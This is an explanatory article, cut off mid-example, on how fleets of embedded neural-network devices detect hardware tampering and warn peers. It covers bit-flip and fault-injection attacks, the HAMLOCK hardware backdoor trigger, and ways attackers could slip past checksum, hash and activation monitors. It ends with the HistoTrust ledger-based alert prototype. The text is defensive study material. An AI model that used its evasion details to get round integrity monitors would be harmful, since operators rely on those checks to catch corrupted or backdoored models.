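# Peer alerts among embedded AI devices after a hardware attack on some of their models

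## Background: hardware attacks on models in devices, and what a peer alert is

A peer alert is a message about a suspected attack that one device sends to others without waiting for a central operator's decision. The devices are machines such as robot controllers, cameras and drones, and each runs its own copy of a trained neural network on its own chips. In a localised attack, an attacker reaches a few devices and changes the stored network or disturbs the hardware it runs on, while the rest of the fleet stays intact. If news of the first case reaches the intact devices in time, they can prepare by checking themselves more often, accepting less from their neighbours or stopping risky work. This temporary state is called vigilance.

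Most parts of a peer alert system come from older research on networks of small devices that check one another's software, defences against computer worms, and robot swarms with faulty members. Their use with neural networks is recent. *Beyond Histotrust* (Pereira, Paulin and Hennebert, 2026) describes a prototype that detects tampering with an embedded neural network and alerts peer devices through a shared ledger.

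### Where the model sits and how it goes wrong

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions with stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards the device only reads them. An embedded model is stored and run on the device itself, which avoids the delay of a round trip to a server and lets camera images or sensor readings stay on the device. But Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* that anyone with physical access to the device also has access to the model. On a small controller, the weights are usually stored in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and are loaded into working memory or the processor when the model runs.

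The harm one wrong bit can do depends on how the device stores numbers. A common 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign *s*, eight for an exponent *e* and 23 for a fraction *m*, giving the value (−1)^*s* × 2^(*e*−127) × 1.*m*. The weight 0.5 has *e* = 126. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes *e* to 254 and the weight to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38, which dominates whatever the network computes from it. Small devices often use 8-bit integers between −128 and 127 instead, together with a scale factor. A single flip then changes the stored integer by at most 128 and cannot take it out of that range.

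In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) measured how the number format of a model's weights affects its resilience. They loaded the weights of four image classifiers into a memory chip in four-megabyte segments, disturbed the chip with one electromagnetic pulse per segment, read the damaged weights back and ran the models on an ordinary graphics card. The pulse corrupted 6 to 7.5% of the bits on average, whatever the format. Nearly all the floating-point models fell to about 0.1% accuracy, the level of random guessing among a thousand classes. The 8-bit version of one large network, VGG-11, kept 68% accuracy, almost exactly its undamaged score, when the pulse hit the middle of the network, but fell to 0.15% when it hit the first layers. Much of that resilience comes from the network's size, since the middle segments belong to one very large layer and each pulse changed only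 about 0.6% of that layer's weights. Smaller 8-bit networks did worse. The test chip had no error correction, which many finished products have, so the results are better evidence of what damaged weights do to a model than of how easily a given product would suffer the damage.

A pulse of this sort damages memory broadly, while a bit-flip attack changes a few chosen bits. Breier and colleagues review earlier results, including a simulated attack in which a 32-bit network lost more than 90% of its accuracy after one well-chosen bit was flipped, and another in which about 13 flips made a network stored in an 8-bit or smaller format misclassify virtually everything. CEA-Leti's *Evaluating the robustness of embedded neural network models* (2024) likewise reported that a handful of flips could badly degrade image networks. A model with 13 wrong bits among millions still loads, runs and returns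 answers in the usual form, so there is no crash to reveal the attack.

Fault injection means disturbing a chip so that it stores or computes a wrong value. An attacker can do this through the power supply or clock signal, or with an electromagnetic pulse or a laser, without changing the software. Software alone can also cause faults, as in Rowhammer, where a program's memory accesses disturb neighbouring memory cells that it has no permission to write to. Some faults change the stored weights and last until someone restores them. Others disrupt the network's computation but leave the stored weights unchanged, which makes them much harder to find afterwards.

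Heat, wear and unstable power also produce wrong values. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots, drones and vehicles, notes that accidents and deliberate attacks can leave hardware in similar corrupted states and lead to the same unsafe movement. The cause may hardly matter for the affected machine, which should stop either way, but it matters a good deal for its peers, because a worn memory cell in one robot is no reason for forty others to slow down.

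### Four attackers and how far each one reaches

*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into four profiles by the access they have. The first two columns below show these profiles. The last two columns follow from the paper's definitions, though the paper does not classify attackers by reach.

| Profile | Access | Can it alter the model in a device? | Likely reach |
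|---|---|---|---|
| A1, input and query | Chooses inputs and sees the normal outputs | No | Any device that runs the same model |
| A2, software control | Controls an application, driver or operating system outside the protected part of the device | Often, by changing files or triggering faults from software | One device, or every device with the same flaw |
| A3, device capture | Holds the device; can read its storage, use debug ports, measure its power use or emissions and attempt limited fault injection | Yes | The devices in hand |
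| A4, laboratory | Can also open the chip and probe it | Yes | A few devices |

Attacks by A3 and A4 are almost necessarily localised, because each additional device requires another visit, theft or day of laboratory work. Laser faults are mostly limited to A4 because, according to Hommes and colleagues, they require removing the chip's packaging and using specialised laboratory instruments. Clock and voltage disturbances need some physical access but don't require opening the chip, and an electromagnetic pulse can work through the packaging, so a captor without a laboratory can attempt any of these. A1's inputs may fool the model, but they change nothing in the device, including the model's weights.

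Oesch and colleagues warn that the profiles are not strictly ranked, since software can trigger some hardware faults and holding a device does not automatically give control of its protected part. They cite two older attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, which broke the protected areas of Arm and Intel processors by misusing the processors' own power management. If an A2 attacker can do this over a network, the second device may take no more effort to attack than the first, and the attack may spread as fast as any warning about it. An A2 attack stays localised only while something limits it, such as a flaw that few devices share or a network that keeps them apart. Peer alerts are most useful when the attacker moves from device to device more slowly than the alert does.

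Oesch and colleagues treat a compromised supply chain and stolen signing keys as dangers separate from the four profiles. If someone hides a malfunction in a model before its official release, every device will hold the bad model and pass every check against the approved version, leaving no healthy devices to warn.

### What one captured device gives away

An attack on one device is usually a good reason to warn the others, because manufacturers tend to ship the same model to every unit. Oesch and colleagues write that when a fleet shares one model, extracting it once compromises all the devices. The attacker can take time to study the copy, look for inputs that fool it, and then use those inputs on other devices. Firmware and communication protocols from the same unit can also help in attacks on the remaining devices.

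*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this danger and a possible remedy. In its threat model, a company distributes an application containing the same neural network to many users. An attacker unpacks one copy, obtains the full network and any defences it contains, and crafts adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make the network answer wrongly. The attacker then presents the same inputs to other people's devices. The study measures how much one exposed device helps an attacker, but it concerns copying a model to cause errors on other devices rather than tampering, since no weights change on any device.

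Their remedy, VeilNN, gives each user a different version of the network. It adds groups of artificial neurons whose contributions cancel out, perturbs the weights so that an attacker cannot simply remove the additions, and then inserts, splits and merges layers so that the versions also differ in structure. Zhang and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, using five methods of crafting adversarial examples. At the recommended strength, 49.19% of the attacks carried over from one version to another failed on average, and 81.19% failed in the best case. They also describe the 49.19% as a reduction in attack success, but they define it as the share of attacks that fail, so roughly half still succeed. Performance on the normal task deviated from the original model's by 3.29% on average.

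Adversarial training, a standard defence that teaches a network to resist such inputs, stopped 0% of the attacks once the attacker had an identical copy. Retraining a separate model for each device stopped 44% of the weakest attacks and 30% of the strongest, while VeilNN stopped 57% and 35%. VeilNN depends heavily on keeping the original, undisguised network from the attacker. Attacks on the disguised versions succeeded 80.03% of the time when the attacker had the original, compared with 45.51% when the attacker had only one disguised version.

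The support for VeilNN is experimental, and the theory behind it is thinner. Zhang and colleagues write a layer's weights as **W** = **UΣV**ᵀ, where **Σ** holds the layer's singular values (roughly, how strongly it stretches its input in each direction), and give two devices slightly different values **Σ**₁ and **Σ**₂. They bound the chance that an attack carries over by a constant times cos θ = tr(**Σ**₁**Σ**₂) / √(tr(**Σ**₁²) tr(**Σ**₂²)). But the derivation assumes small changes. If no singular value changes by more than a tenth, cos θ cannot fall below about 0.98, so the bound tightens by only about 2%, which does not explain why half the attacks fail. The experiments also leave open what happens when an attacker captures several versions and compares them. Oesch and colleagues expect the benefit of such diversity to shrink as the attacker captures more devices.

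Hours or weeks may pass between the first capture and the attacker's first use of what they learned, and a peer alert is most useful in that interval. But an attacker who only copies the weights leaves them unchanged, so an alarm that detects altered weights won't go off. The alert then has to be triggered by another sign of capture, such as an opened casing or a device dropping off the network.

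### A camera that no longer matches its reference

Suppose a camera counts people at a station entrance. Before delivery, the manufacturer runs the approved weights through a hash function, which reduces any block of data to a short fingerprint called a digest. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different digest. The manufacturer keeps the digest of the approved weights as the reference.

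The camera also contains a root of trust. NIST's *roots of trust* entry defines these as highly reliable components that perform specific, critical security functions. Here it is a small protected part of the chip that holds a secret key and runs checks that the camera's main software cannot alter. One night a fault flips one bit in the stored weights. In the morning another machine, the verifier, requests the camera's state and includes a fresh random number in the request. The root of trust reads the weights, computes their digest, and signs the digest together with the random number. This signed statement is an attestation, and the random number prevents anyone from passing off an old one as current. The verifier compares the digest with the reference, finds that they differ, and records a model mismatch.

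The verifier can be another device instead of a server at headquarters. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a general scheme published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2023, separates the verifier from the relying party, which acts on the verifier's finding, but allows one device to fill both roles. A second camera across the hall could therefore query the first, check its answer and stop using its counts. If both cameras run the same weights, the second can take the reference from its own copy, provided that copy is sound. If the manufacturer has given each camera a different version, as in VeilNN, the second camera needs a trustworthy list of every camera's reference.

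A matching digest does not prove that a device is running the correct model. Oesch and colleagues point out that a hash reported by untrusted software is weak evidence, and that even a trustworthy measurement shows only that the stored model was correct at that moment, not that a later computation used it. A fault that occurs only during computation can leave the digest unchanged. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not whether the cause was an attacker, a worn memory cell or an unregistered update. Other checks monitor the model's behaviour instead of its stored bits, but they also miss some faults.

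### The five steps of an alert

Between the flipped bit in one camera and a change in the behaviour of another, five things have to happen.

1. **Detect.** Some device, either the attacked one or a neighbour, finds a sign of the attack, such as a model mismatch, odd outputs or silence where there should be a regular signal. Everything later depends on how often this check runs and what it can see.
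2. **Authenticate.** The message needs proof of who sent it and that it is recent and unaltered, normally through a key in the sender's root of trust. Without this step anyone with a radio could alarm the fleet. The proof covers the origin of the message only, and a genuine sender can still be wrong.
3. **Deliver.** The alert has to reach the devices that could be next, over links that may be slow, broken or partly in the attacker's hands. A captured device that sits on the route can simply drop the message.
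4. **Judge.** Each recipient decides whether to believe the alert and whether it applies to its own situation. An attacker who controls a device together with its keys can send perfectly authentic lies. Engineers call a device that may behave in any way at all, lying included, Byzantine, and a common precaution is to wait for several independent reports, which costs time.
5. **Respond.** The recipient checks its own model, ignores the suspect, enters a state of vigilance or restores a clean copy of its weights. This step can do damage too. Oesch and colleagues warn that a false alarm which grounds a sound drone, or cuts off a patient's heart monitor, may do no less harm than the attacker would have done. A safe response therefore depends on what the device is for.

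A peer alert works only as well as its weakest step. Delivering it in a tenth of a second is of little use if the check that triggers it runs once a day, and perfect detection achieves nothing if the recipients have no safe way to act on the alert. The steps can also overlap. For instance, when a neighbour notices that a device has gone silent, detection happens outside the attacked device, so the attacker gains nothing by seizing that device's transmitter.

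Central monitoring can share the first two steps but differs from delivery onward. Devices report to one operator or server, which compares the reports, decides what they mean and sends out orders. Oesch and colleagues describe fleet protection largely along these lines, with an approved list of models and settings for every device, periodic test inputs with known answers, and the power to revoke a device's credentials. A centre can detect that three cameras from the same delivery failed in one night, which any one camera might be unable to notice, and it can put a person in charge of a costly decision such as halting a production line. But devices must be able to reach the centre. Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier as one way attestation can fail, and an attacker who cuts the link or takes over the centre blocks every warning that depends on it. Peer alerts remove that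 dependence by letting devices judge for themselves, but each device then has to decide with less information, less computing power and no human at hand. A fleet can use both methods, with neighbours taking cautious, reversible steps at once and the centre deciding later what to exclude or repair.

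## How one device finds that its model has changed

A device can look for tampering by comparing its stored weights with a reference, watching the numbers that pass between the network's layers, or running test inputs whose correct answers it already knows. Each check misses some attacks and limits what the device can truthfully tell its peers.

### Comparing the weights with a reference

The station camera computed one digest over all its weights, and the robot prototype in *Beyond Histotrust* also uses a digest. Such a check covers every stored bit, but it takes long enough that a device would normally run it only at intervals. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which attackers evaded periodic checks by striking while the model was running. It instead checks each block of weights whenever the device loads it from main memory into the processor's cache. This happens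 during every inference (one run of the network on an input), so the check has to be very fast.

To design RADAR, a check that needs little computation, Li and colleagues studied the attack they wanted to stop. Progressive bit search, then the strongest known bit-flip attack, uses the network's gradients (how strongly its error depends on each weight) to pick the most damaging bits. They ran it 100 times on each of two image networks with 8-bit weights, flipping ten bits per run. All 1,000 flips on the smaller network, ResNet-20, hit the top bit of a weight, as did 913 of the 1,000 on ResNet-18. Flipping the top bit shifts an 8-bit weight by exactly 128, and most of the targets were small weights that became very large. RADAR therefore looks mainly for shifts of 128.

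The device splits each layer's weights into groups, adds up each group to get a sum *M*, and derives a two-bit signature:

*S*_A = ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2, *S*_B = ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2

Suppose a group sums to 1,000. The two divisions give 3 and 7, both odd, so the signature is 11. An attacker flips the top bit of a weight of 5, which becomes −123. The sum drops to 872 and the signature changes to 10. A second flip in the same direction brings the sum to 744 and the signature to 01, which is still wrong. But if the second flip raises the sum instead, the total returns to 1,000 and the check passes. RADAR uses a secret key to reverse the sign of some weights before the addition, and it takes each group's weights from scattered positions in the layer, so the attacker doesn't know which flips would cancel.

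The correct signatures sit in on-chip memory, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker cannot reach. They take up 5.6 KB for ResNet-18 with groups of 512 weights, and 8.2 KB for ResNet-20 with groups of eight. RADAR caught about 96% of flips on ResNet-18. In a simulated processor, it added 1.83% to ResNet-18's running time and 5.27% to ResNet-20's. When a group fails the check, the device sets all its weights to zero, which works fairly well because most weights are already close to zero. Ten flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%, and zeroing the failed groups raised it to 60.69%, or 66.33% with groups of 128.

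An attacker can flip the second-highest bit of a weight instead of the highest. Li and colleagues estimate that about 30 of these flips do as much damage to ResNet-20 as ten flips of the highest bit. The two-bit signature is worse at catching flips of the second-highest bit. A third signature bit covers them but requires more storage.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, made a different trade: their check reacts to a change in any bit, but only in a few layers. They first estimate how much the network's error *L* would change if the sign of a weight *p* flipped, using the score (*p* · ∂*L*/∂*p*)². The layers whose five highest scores have the largest average become checkpoints. For each checkpoint the device stores an 8-bit hash. It starts from a table *T* that lists the numbers 0 to 255 in random order, and then works through the layer's weights *x*₁, *x*₂, … in a secret sequence:

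*h*ᵢ = *T*[*h*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *x*ᵢ]

Here ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. No two entries in *T* are equal, so a change to one weight always changes the final hash. If the attacker changes several weights in a layer, there is a 1 in 256 chance that a later change undoes the effect of an earlier one.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked each of six image networks 50 times using progressive bit search. Hashing one layer was enough to detect every attack on two of the networks, while MobileNetV2 needed five, the most of the six. There were no false alarms because unchanged weights always produce the same hash. Each checkpoint takes 257 bytes, and the check ran alongside the network in 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds. They report that HASHTAG is more than 170 times faster than RADAR relative to each network's running time, but this overstates its advantage because the ResNet-18 baseline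 for HASHTAG was a 20.9-second run on the test board's ordinary processor. The board's graphics processor ran the same network in 0.2 seconds, and a two-layer check takes about 0.35% of that time.

HASHTAG's larger weakness is that it doesn't hash every layer. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers are hashed, but the attack they tested wasn't designed to avoid those layers. Bit flips confined to the other layers would raise no alarm, although the attacker might need more flips. Hashing all 53 layers of MobileNetV2 would remove this weakness, but it would take about 14 KB of storage and extra computing time.

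### When the attacker changes the program instead

RADAR and HASHTAG both assume that the checking code is sound. This is risky for a compiled model, which is a standalone program that holds the weights, the instructions and any checks together. In *BITSHIELD*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Chen, Yuan and colleagues flipped every instruction bit of 13 compiled image networks, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of these flips reduced the network to guessing. In one example, a flip turned a copy instruction into two instructions that leave the current function early, so the program would skip any checksum comparison later in that function. The flip doesn't change the weights, so their digest still matches.

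BitShield responds with two guards. Before each layer, the program computes a checksum of its own instructions and deliberately crashes if the result is wrong. (A crashed program cannot warn anyone, so another part of the device, or a neighbour, has to notice the crash.) Since an attacker could disable this comparison too, a second guard examines how the network arrives at its answers. It measures how far the network's output is from a uniform guess over all classes, computes the gradient *g* of that distance with respect to the last layer's weights, and adds up the absolute values in *g*. Before release, the developer records the smallest, largest and average totals over the training data, *G*_min, *G*_max and *G*_avg. An answer counts as normal if its total lies between

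*G*_min − 0.3(*G*_avg − *G*_min) and *G*_max + 0.3(*G*_max − *G*_avg).

Chen and colleagues also tie the second guard to the program's instructions. The developer scrambles some values that the guard needs, using the checksum of the correct instructions as the key. The program unscrambles them with the checksum it computes while running. If anyone has altered the instructions, the key is wrong, so the guard gets the wrong values and its total will probably fall outside the normal range.

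Chen and colleagues tested BitShield against simulated Rowhammer attackers who knew its full design. None of the 5,000 attacks on the instructions succeeded, but 7.48% of the 2,500 attacks on the weights did. BitShield increased running time by 2.47% on average. They report an overall mitigation rate of 97.51%, which includes attacks that never raised an alarm. In 2,346 of the instruction attacks, the attacker found no usable bit and gave up, and in another 143 the damage was too small to count. BitShield detected the other 2,511 instruction attacks, about half, and 2,225 of the weight attacks, or 89%. These detection figures are more useful for peer alerts, because only a detected attack produces a warning.

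### Watching the network at work

BitShield's second guard checks only the last layer. In October 2026, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues proposed in *BARE-AI* to monitor every layer with small counters built into the AI chip. The counters summarise a layer's activations, the numbers it passes on for a given input. The statistics include the activations' mean and variance, the share close to zero (sparsity), how evenly they spread over the possible values (entropy), the sum of their squares (energy) and how heavy the tails of their distribution are (kurtosis). Others measure how far the activations have drifted from a stored profile of the healthy network. The manufacturer records this profile before delivery, so the device doesn't have to run a second, clean copy of the network.

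A small classifier called PULSE reads these statistics during each inference and decides whether the model looks healthy. It learns the difference beforehand from runs of clean and deliberately damaged networks. If PULSE reports an attack, the device looks for the damaged layers with the Activation Shift Index (ASI). For a layer with *k* statistics *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ, the index is the average relative change from the clean profile:

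ASI = (1/*k*) Σⱼ |(*v*ⱼ(now) − *v*ⱼ(clean)) / (*v*ⱼ(clean) + δ)|

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. With just two statistics, a fall in sparsity from 0.60 to 0.45 and a rise in energy from 200 to 300 give an index of (0.25 + 0.50)/2 = 0.375. The device subtracts the layer's usual index from this value and flags the layer if the remainder is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

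For each weight *w* in a flagged layer, the repair then computes *z* = (*w* − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's clean weights, and resets the weight to μ if |*z*| exceeds a threshold. In a layer with μ = 0 and σ = 0.05, for example, if a bit flip in the exponent turns a weight of 0.04 into about 10³⁷, the repair sets it to 0, which is wrong by only 0.04.

Rahaman and colleagues tested this on image networks and on three small language models. The table shows some of their results. "Sign flips" are attacks that reverse the sign of large weights.

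| Model | Flips | Accuracy before attack | After attack | After repair | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 15 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 97.8% |
| ViT-B (images) | 20 | 85.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-18 (images, easier task) | 100 sign flips | 93.1% | 29.3% | 46.9% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B (images) | 100 sign flips | 81.2% | 24.9% | 41.8% | 96.3% |
| BERT-Large (language) | 200 | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9% | 74.0% |
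| Llama-3.2-1B (language) | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (language) | 100 | 67.8% | 15.0% | 28.0% | 84.0% |

The language models recover very little. Rahaman and colleagues say this is because the models are deep, so errors build up from layer to layer, and because the layer mean is not the weight's original value. They name MMLU as the benchmark for Llama, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, so the repaired model is barely better than chance. A device should load a clean copy of a language model in this state before using it again.

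They describe recovery for image networks as near clean, which is true of the first two rows but not of the sign flips. The formula suggests why. In a layer whose mean is near zero, changing a weight from 0.12 to −0.12 barely changes |*z*|, so the repair resets the weight only if it would also have reset the healthy one. Another of their tables lists a "recovery" of 94.1% for what appears to be the same damaged ResNet-18. That is higher than the network's accuracy before the attack, so it can't be ordinary accuracy.

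Detection is the stronger half of BARE-AI, though its accuracy depends on which bits the attacker flips. In 32-bit weights, PULSE was 95–98% accurate on exponent flips, 90–93% on sign flips and 70–75% on fraction flips, which do the least damage. In a separate test with a single random flip, it was 91.3% accurate. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures, which would imply about 79% because 23 of the 32 bits belong to the fraction. The false alarm rate in that test was 4.2%. If that rate applies to every inference, a camera that analyses one image per second would raise about 150 false alarms an hour, which matters even more once other devices react to each one.

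Nobody has yet run the detector on a chip. Rahaman and colleagues tested it in software on a graphics card, using a large ensemble of classifiers, whereas the chip would run a compact substitute. They estimate from a circuit design that it would add under 3% to energy use, under 4% to chip area and about 10% to running time. One of the most informative statistics in their ranking was the network's loss, but calculating it normally requires the correct answer, which a deployed camera doesn't have. They also leave open how the monitor copes with harmless changes in its surroundings, such as the first snow outside a station. The monitor's own data sit in a type of memory that Rowhammer cannot disturb, but this doesn't rule out interference from a laser or a voltage glitch.

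### Asking questions with known answers

The third kind of check treats the network as a sealed box. The manufacturer records the healthy network's answers to a set of inputs, and later the device, or a neighbour, runs the same inputs and looks for differences. If each input has a probability *p* of exposing a given change, independently of the others, then *s* inputs expose it with probability *c* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, use this formula to show how much the choice of inputs matters. To be 99% sure of noticing a change, a tester needs seven inputs if half of them react to it, but 459 if only 1% do. (Le Merrer and Trédan round both numbers down by one.)

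Crude attacks are easy to catch this way. When 15 bit flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, at least 69.7% of ordinary images get a different answer, so testing four images gives a 99% chance of detecting the attack. Subtle changes are much harder to catch. When Le Merrer and Trédan retrained, compressed and otherwise altered networks that read handwritten digits, fewer than 2% of ordinary test images got a different answer, and some changes went undetected after 100 images.

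They got better results with markers, which are inputs chosen because a slight change in the network is likely to change the answer. One method distorts an ordinary image until the network only just gets it wrong. In the best case, the answer changed for 86% of these markers. When the network had been given a hidden trigger, the answer changed for about 45% of images of random black and white dots, compared with 5% of ordinary images. But 100 markers failed to detect a compression that lowered accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. They tested no bit-flip attacks, so the rates could differ for those.

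This check produces no false alarms if the network always gives the same answer to the same input, but it depends on secrecy. Oesch and colleagues warn that a compromised device may recognise test inputs and answer them correctly, and that an attacker who has extracted the model already knows the right answers. Random dots are presumably easier to recognise as test inputs than a slightly distorted photograph.

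### Between the check and the use

Suppose the camera's root of trust checks the weights in flash memory at eight o'clock and finds the right digest. The camera then loads the weights into working memory, where an attacker flips a bit. The counts are now wrong, but the digest of the flash copy will still be right at nine. RADAR narrows this gap by checking the weights on their way to the processor, but it misses faults that occur later, in the cache or in the arithmetic. A second processor creates a similar gap. Oesch and colleagues point out that measuring the main processor does not verify an accelerator attached to it, and that even a sound accelerator cannot prevent tampering with the input beforehand or the result afterwards.

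Activation monitors and test inputs check the computation itself, so in principle they can reveal faults that leave the stored weights intact. But BARE-AI's tests covered only flipped weights, and a test input reveals a brief fault only if it runs during the fault.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits the division between model and hardware to make a device misread any image containing a trigger, such as a small red square. The attacker adjusts at most three neurons so that they respond unusually strongly to the trigger. One malicious circuit in the chip monitors a few bits of those neurons' activations, and a second then changes the network's final scores. The attack always worked on three standard image tasks, and its circuits needed as little as 0.01% extra area and power. The same model classifies even triggered images correctly on hardware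 without these circuits, so testing the model alone does not reveal the attack.

HAMLOCK changes the weights slightly, so a digest taken before the change would differ. But a buyer who downloads the altered model will compute the reference digest from that version. If the chip's manufacturer makes the change, it also builds the hardware that reports the digest. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious circuit could bypass their monitor. Test inputs run on the complete device would produce a wrong answer only if one of them happened to contain the trigger. The malicious circuits are added during design or manufacture, so neighbouring devices may well carry them too.

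### What the alert can report

After a failed weight check, a device can report that a bit changed, and usually in which layer or group, but it cannot infer that the model now works badly. Li and colleagues cite a result in which 100 random flips reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The positions of the flips would be more useful to peers because they could help distinguish an attack from random wear. Random wear should hit the top bit of an 8-bit weight about one time in eight, so the chance of ten random flips all hitting top bits is roughly one in a billion. RADAR's and HASHTAG's signatures are too short to show which bits flipped, but a device with a clean copy of its weights could compare it with the current weights and include the pattern of flips in its alert.

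An activation monitor supports only the weaker claim that *behaviour is unusual*. The alert can include the layer and the size of the shift, but a strange scene may have caused it rather than a damaged model, and a neighbouring device viewing the same scene may detect the same shift. A failed test input shows that *an answer was wrong*, which is direct evidence of a malfunction but doesn't locate the fault.

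The alert should therefore name the check that prompted it. Baciu, Braeken and colleagues (2024) argue in *Secure TinyML on Edge Devices* that a bare hash value is not enough evidence, because other machines need structured statements they can interpret. Their prototype, on a small microcontroller board, issues one signed statement about the device and another about its model. A recipient with results from several checks can also draw conclusions that no single check allows. If the digest is wrong but the test answers are right, the damage may be harmless or may take effect only when triggered. If the digest is right but the answers are wrong, the fault is probably in the computation or the hardware, and reloading the weights from storage may not fix it.

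## The HistoTrust robots: alerts through a shared ledger

The closest published test of peer alerts between devices with neural networks runs on HistoTrust, a platform first meant to settle disputes. CEA-Leti, a French research institute for electronics, wanted industrial robots to certify the data they produce. Manufacturers, operators and maintenance workers would then share one proof and could work out who was responsible when something went wrong, according to *Industrial companies look to unfalsifiable, shareable blockchain* (2021), a notice from Minatec, the institute's Grenoble campus.

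### A platform for companies that don't trust one another

A car maker may use robots from one supplier, a neural network trained by another firm and a maintenance crew from a third. Each company has data it doesn't want to show the others, and each has a reason to blame someone else for a bad batch. *HistoTrust* (Paulin, Hennebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for this situation, in which each company keeps its own data and its devices write attestations about that data to a ledger all the companies share. In a dispute, an auditor can ask for the raw data and check whether it matches what the device attested at the time.

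Each device's root of trust consists of two pieces of hardware. A separate security chip, the ST33, stores the secret keys. The device uses those keys inside TrustZone, a protected area of its Arm processor that ordinary programs cannot read. Paulin and colleagues describe the design as robust against software attacks and well protected against fault injection. TrustZone is probably the weaker part because it shares a processor with the ordinary software, and attacks such as CLKSCREW can exploit that sharing.

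Paulin, Joud and colleagues (2023), in *HistoTrust*, extended the platform to neural networks. Their example was a robot that recognises digits and attests its network's answers along with the other relevant data. They consider three threats, which are negligence, deliberate destruction or forgery, and theft by a competitor, and they treat the robot's own supplier as a possible culprit in all three. They present the ledger as a way to make the network's behaviour explainable, and *Beyond Histotrust* cites the EU's AI Act as the reason a company would need that. The ledger records the network's answers in order, which helps an auditor find when they changed, but it doesn't explain why the network gave them.

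CEA-Leti's *HistoTrust* (2026) describes a demonstrator in which circuit boards emulate industrial robots, analyse pre-recorded images and record the network's behaviour at regular intervals. Timings from such a set-up reflect real processors, real signatures and a real ledger, but since no robot arms move, they don't include the seconds that a heavy arm may need to stop safely.

Until 2023, the ledger was meant to help people reconstruct events afterwards. *Beyond Histotrust* adds a check on the stored model and a program on the ledger that notifies other robots when the check fails, so the same records can also serve as a warning during an attack.

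### Blocks, contracts and approved signers

A blockchain is a list of records that several computers keep in identical copies. New records enter the list in batches called blocks, and each block includes the digest of the block before it. If *H* is the hash function and *R*ᵢ stands for the records in block *i*, the digest of that block is

*D*ᵢ = *H*(*D*ᵢ₋₁, *R*ᵢ)

Altering a record in block 40 changes *D*₄₀ and therefore every later digest, so the altered copy no longer matches the others. This protects a record only after it has entered the list, so it protects a false statement that a device signs and submits just as securely as a true one.

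A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger. A device calls it by sending a signed message called a transaction. Every computer that maintains the ledger then runs the program on the same input and gets the same result. The contract can change stored records and emit events, which are short notices that other machines can subscribe to.

The computers that share a ledger need a way to decide which block comes next. In Bitcoin, they compete at a calculation that takes a lot of computing power (proof of work), which makes cheating hard as long as honest participants have most of that power. A small network has little computing power to protect it. Szilágyi (2017), in *EIP-225*, describes how malicious actors exploited this weakness in February 2017 to disrupt Ropsten, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. A proof-of-work ledger run by three or four companies on a factory floor would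 be even easier to overpower.

Proof of authority replaces the competition with a list of approved computers, called signers or validators. According to EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, the operators of these computers stake their identity and must keep the machines free of intruders. Szilágyi specifies one such protocol, Clique, which the 2023 HistoTrust paper cites. In Clique, signers take turns, with a fixed minimum interval between blocks. If there are *N* signers, each may sign at most one of any ⌊*N*/2⌋ + 1 consecutive blocks.

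With five signers, that means one block in three, so the ledger can keep growing if two of them fail. If a third fails, the ledger stops growing and no alert gets through until a signer returns. If an attacker cuts the factory network in two, robots on the side with only two signers cannot warn any other robot, even one at the next workstation. The ledger removes the dependence on a single central server, but the robots still need a connection to a majority of signers.

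Dishonest signers are a separate problem because they could censor transactions or reorganise the chain, as Ethereum's documentation warns in *Proof-of-authority (PoA)*. Robohub's *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* describes smart contracts as code that no one can manipulate or stop, which is too strong for a ledger with a few approved signers. One dishonest signer out of five can only delay an alert, because the next honest signer will include it in a later block. Three acting together can build the chain without the other two and leave out any alert they like.

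This possibility is hard to dismiss because the platform's threat model includes the robot supplier. If the companies on the production line also run the signers, a supplier may not want an attack on its robots recorded, though it would need enough partners to form a majority. The experiments in *Beyond Histotrust* aimed to show that the alert is feasible and to measure how long it takes, not to test it against dishonest signers.

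According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a machine-written summary of the 2026 paper, the platform also records digests of the private ledger on a public blockchain. If the signers later rewrite the ledger, it will no longer match the digests. This safeguard is only partial, because an alert that the signers never accepted is not recorded in either place.

### One alert from start to finish

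In this example, three robots owned by three companies work on one production line, each reading the numbers stamped on car parts. An attacker has reached the factory's network and knows where the model is stored in robot A's flash memory. In OwnYourAI's scenario, the attacker gradually changes the model's weights, possibly by sending very small messages, so that the robot starts making mistakes nobody can explain.

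Robot A computes a digest of the model's memory area at every inference. It compares this digest with the reference inside TrustZone, where the attacker's messages cannot change the result. If the two differ, robot A prepares and signs a transaction for the alert contract. Every Ethereum transaction contains a running number, so an eavesdropper cannot resend the alert later to cause a second alarm.

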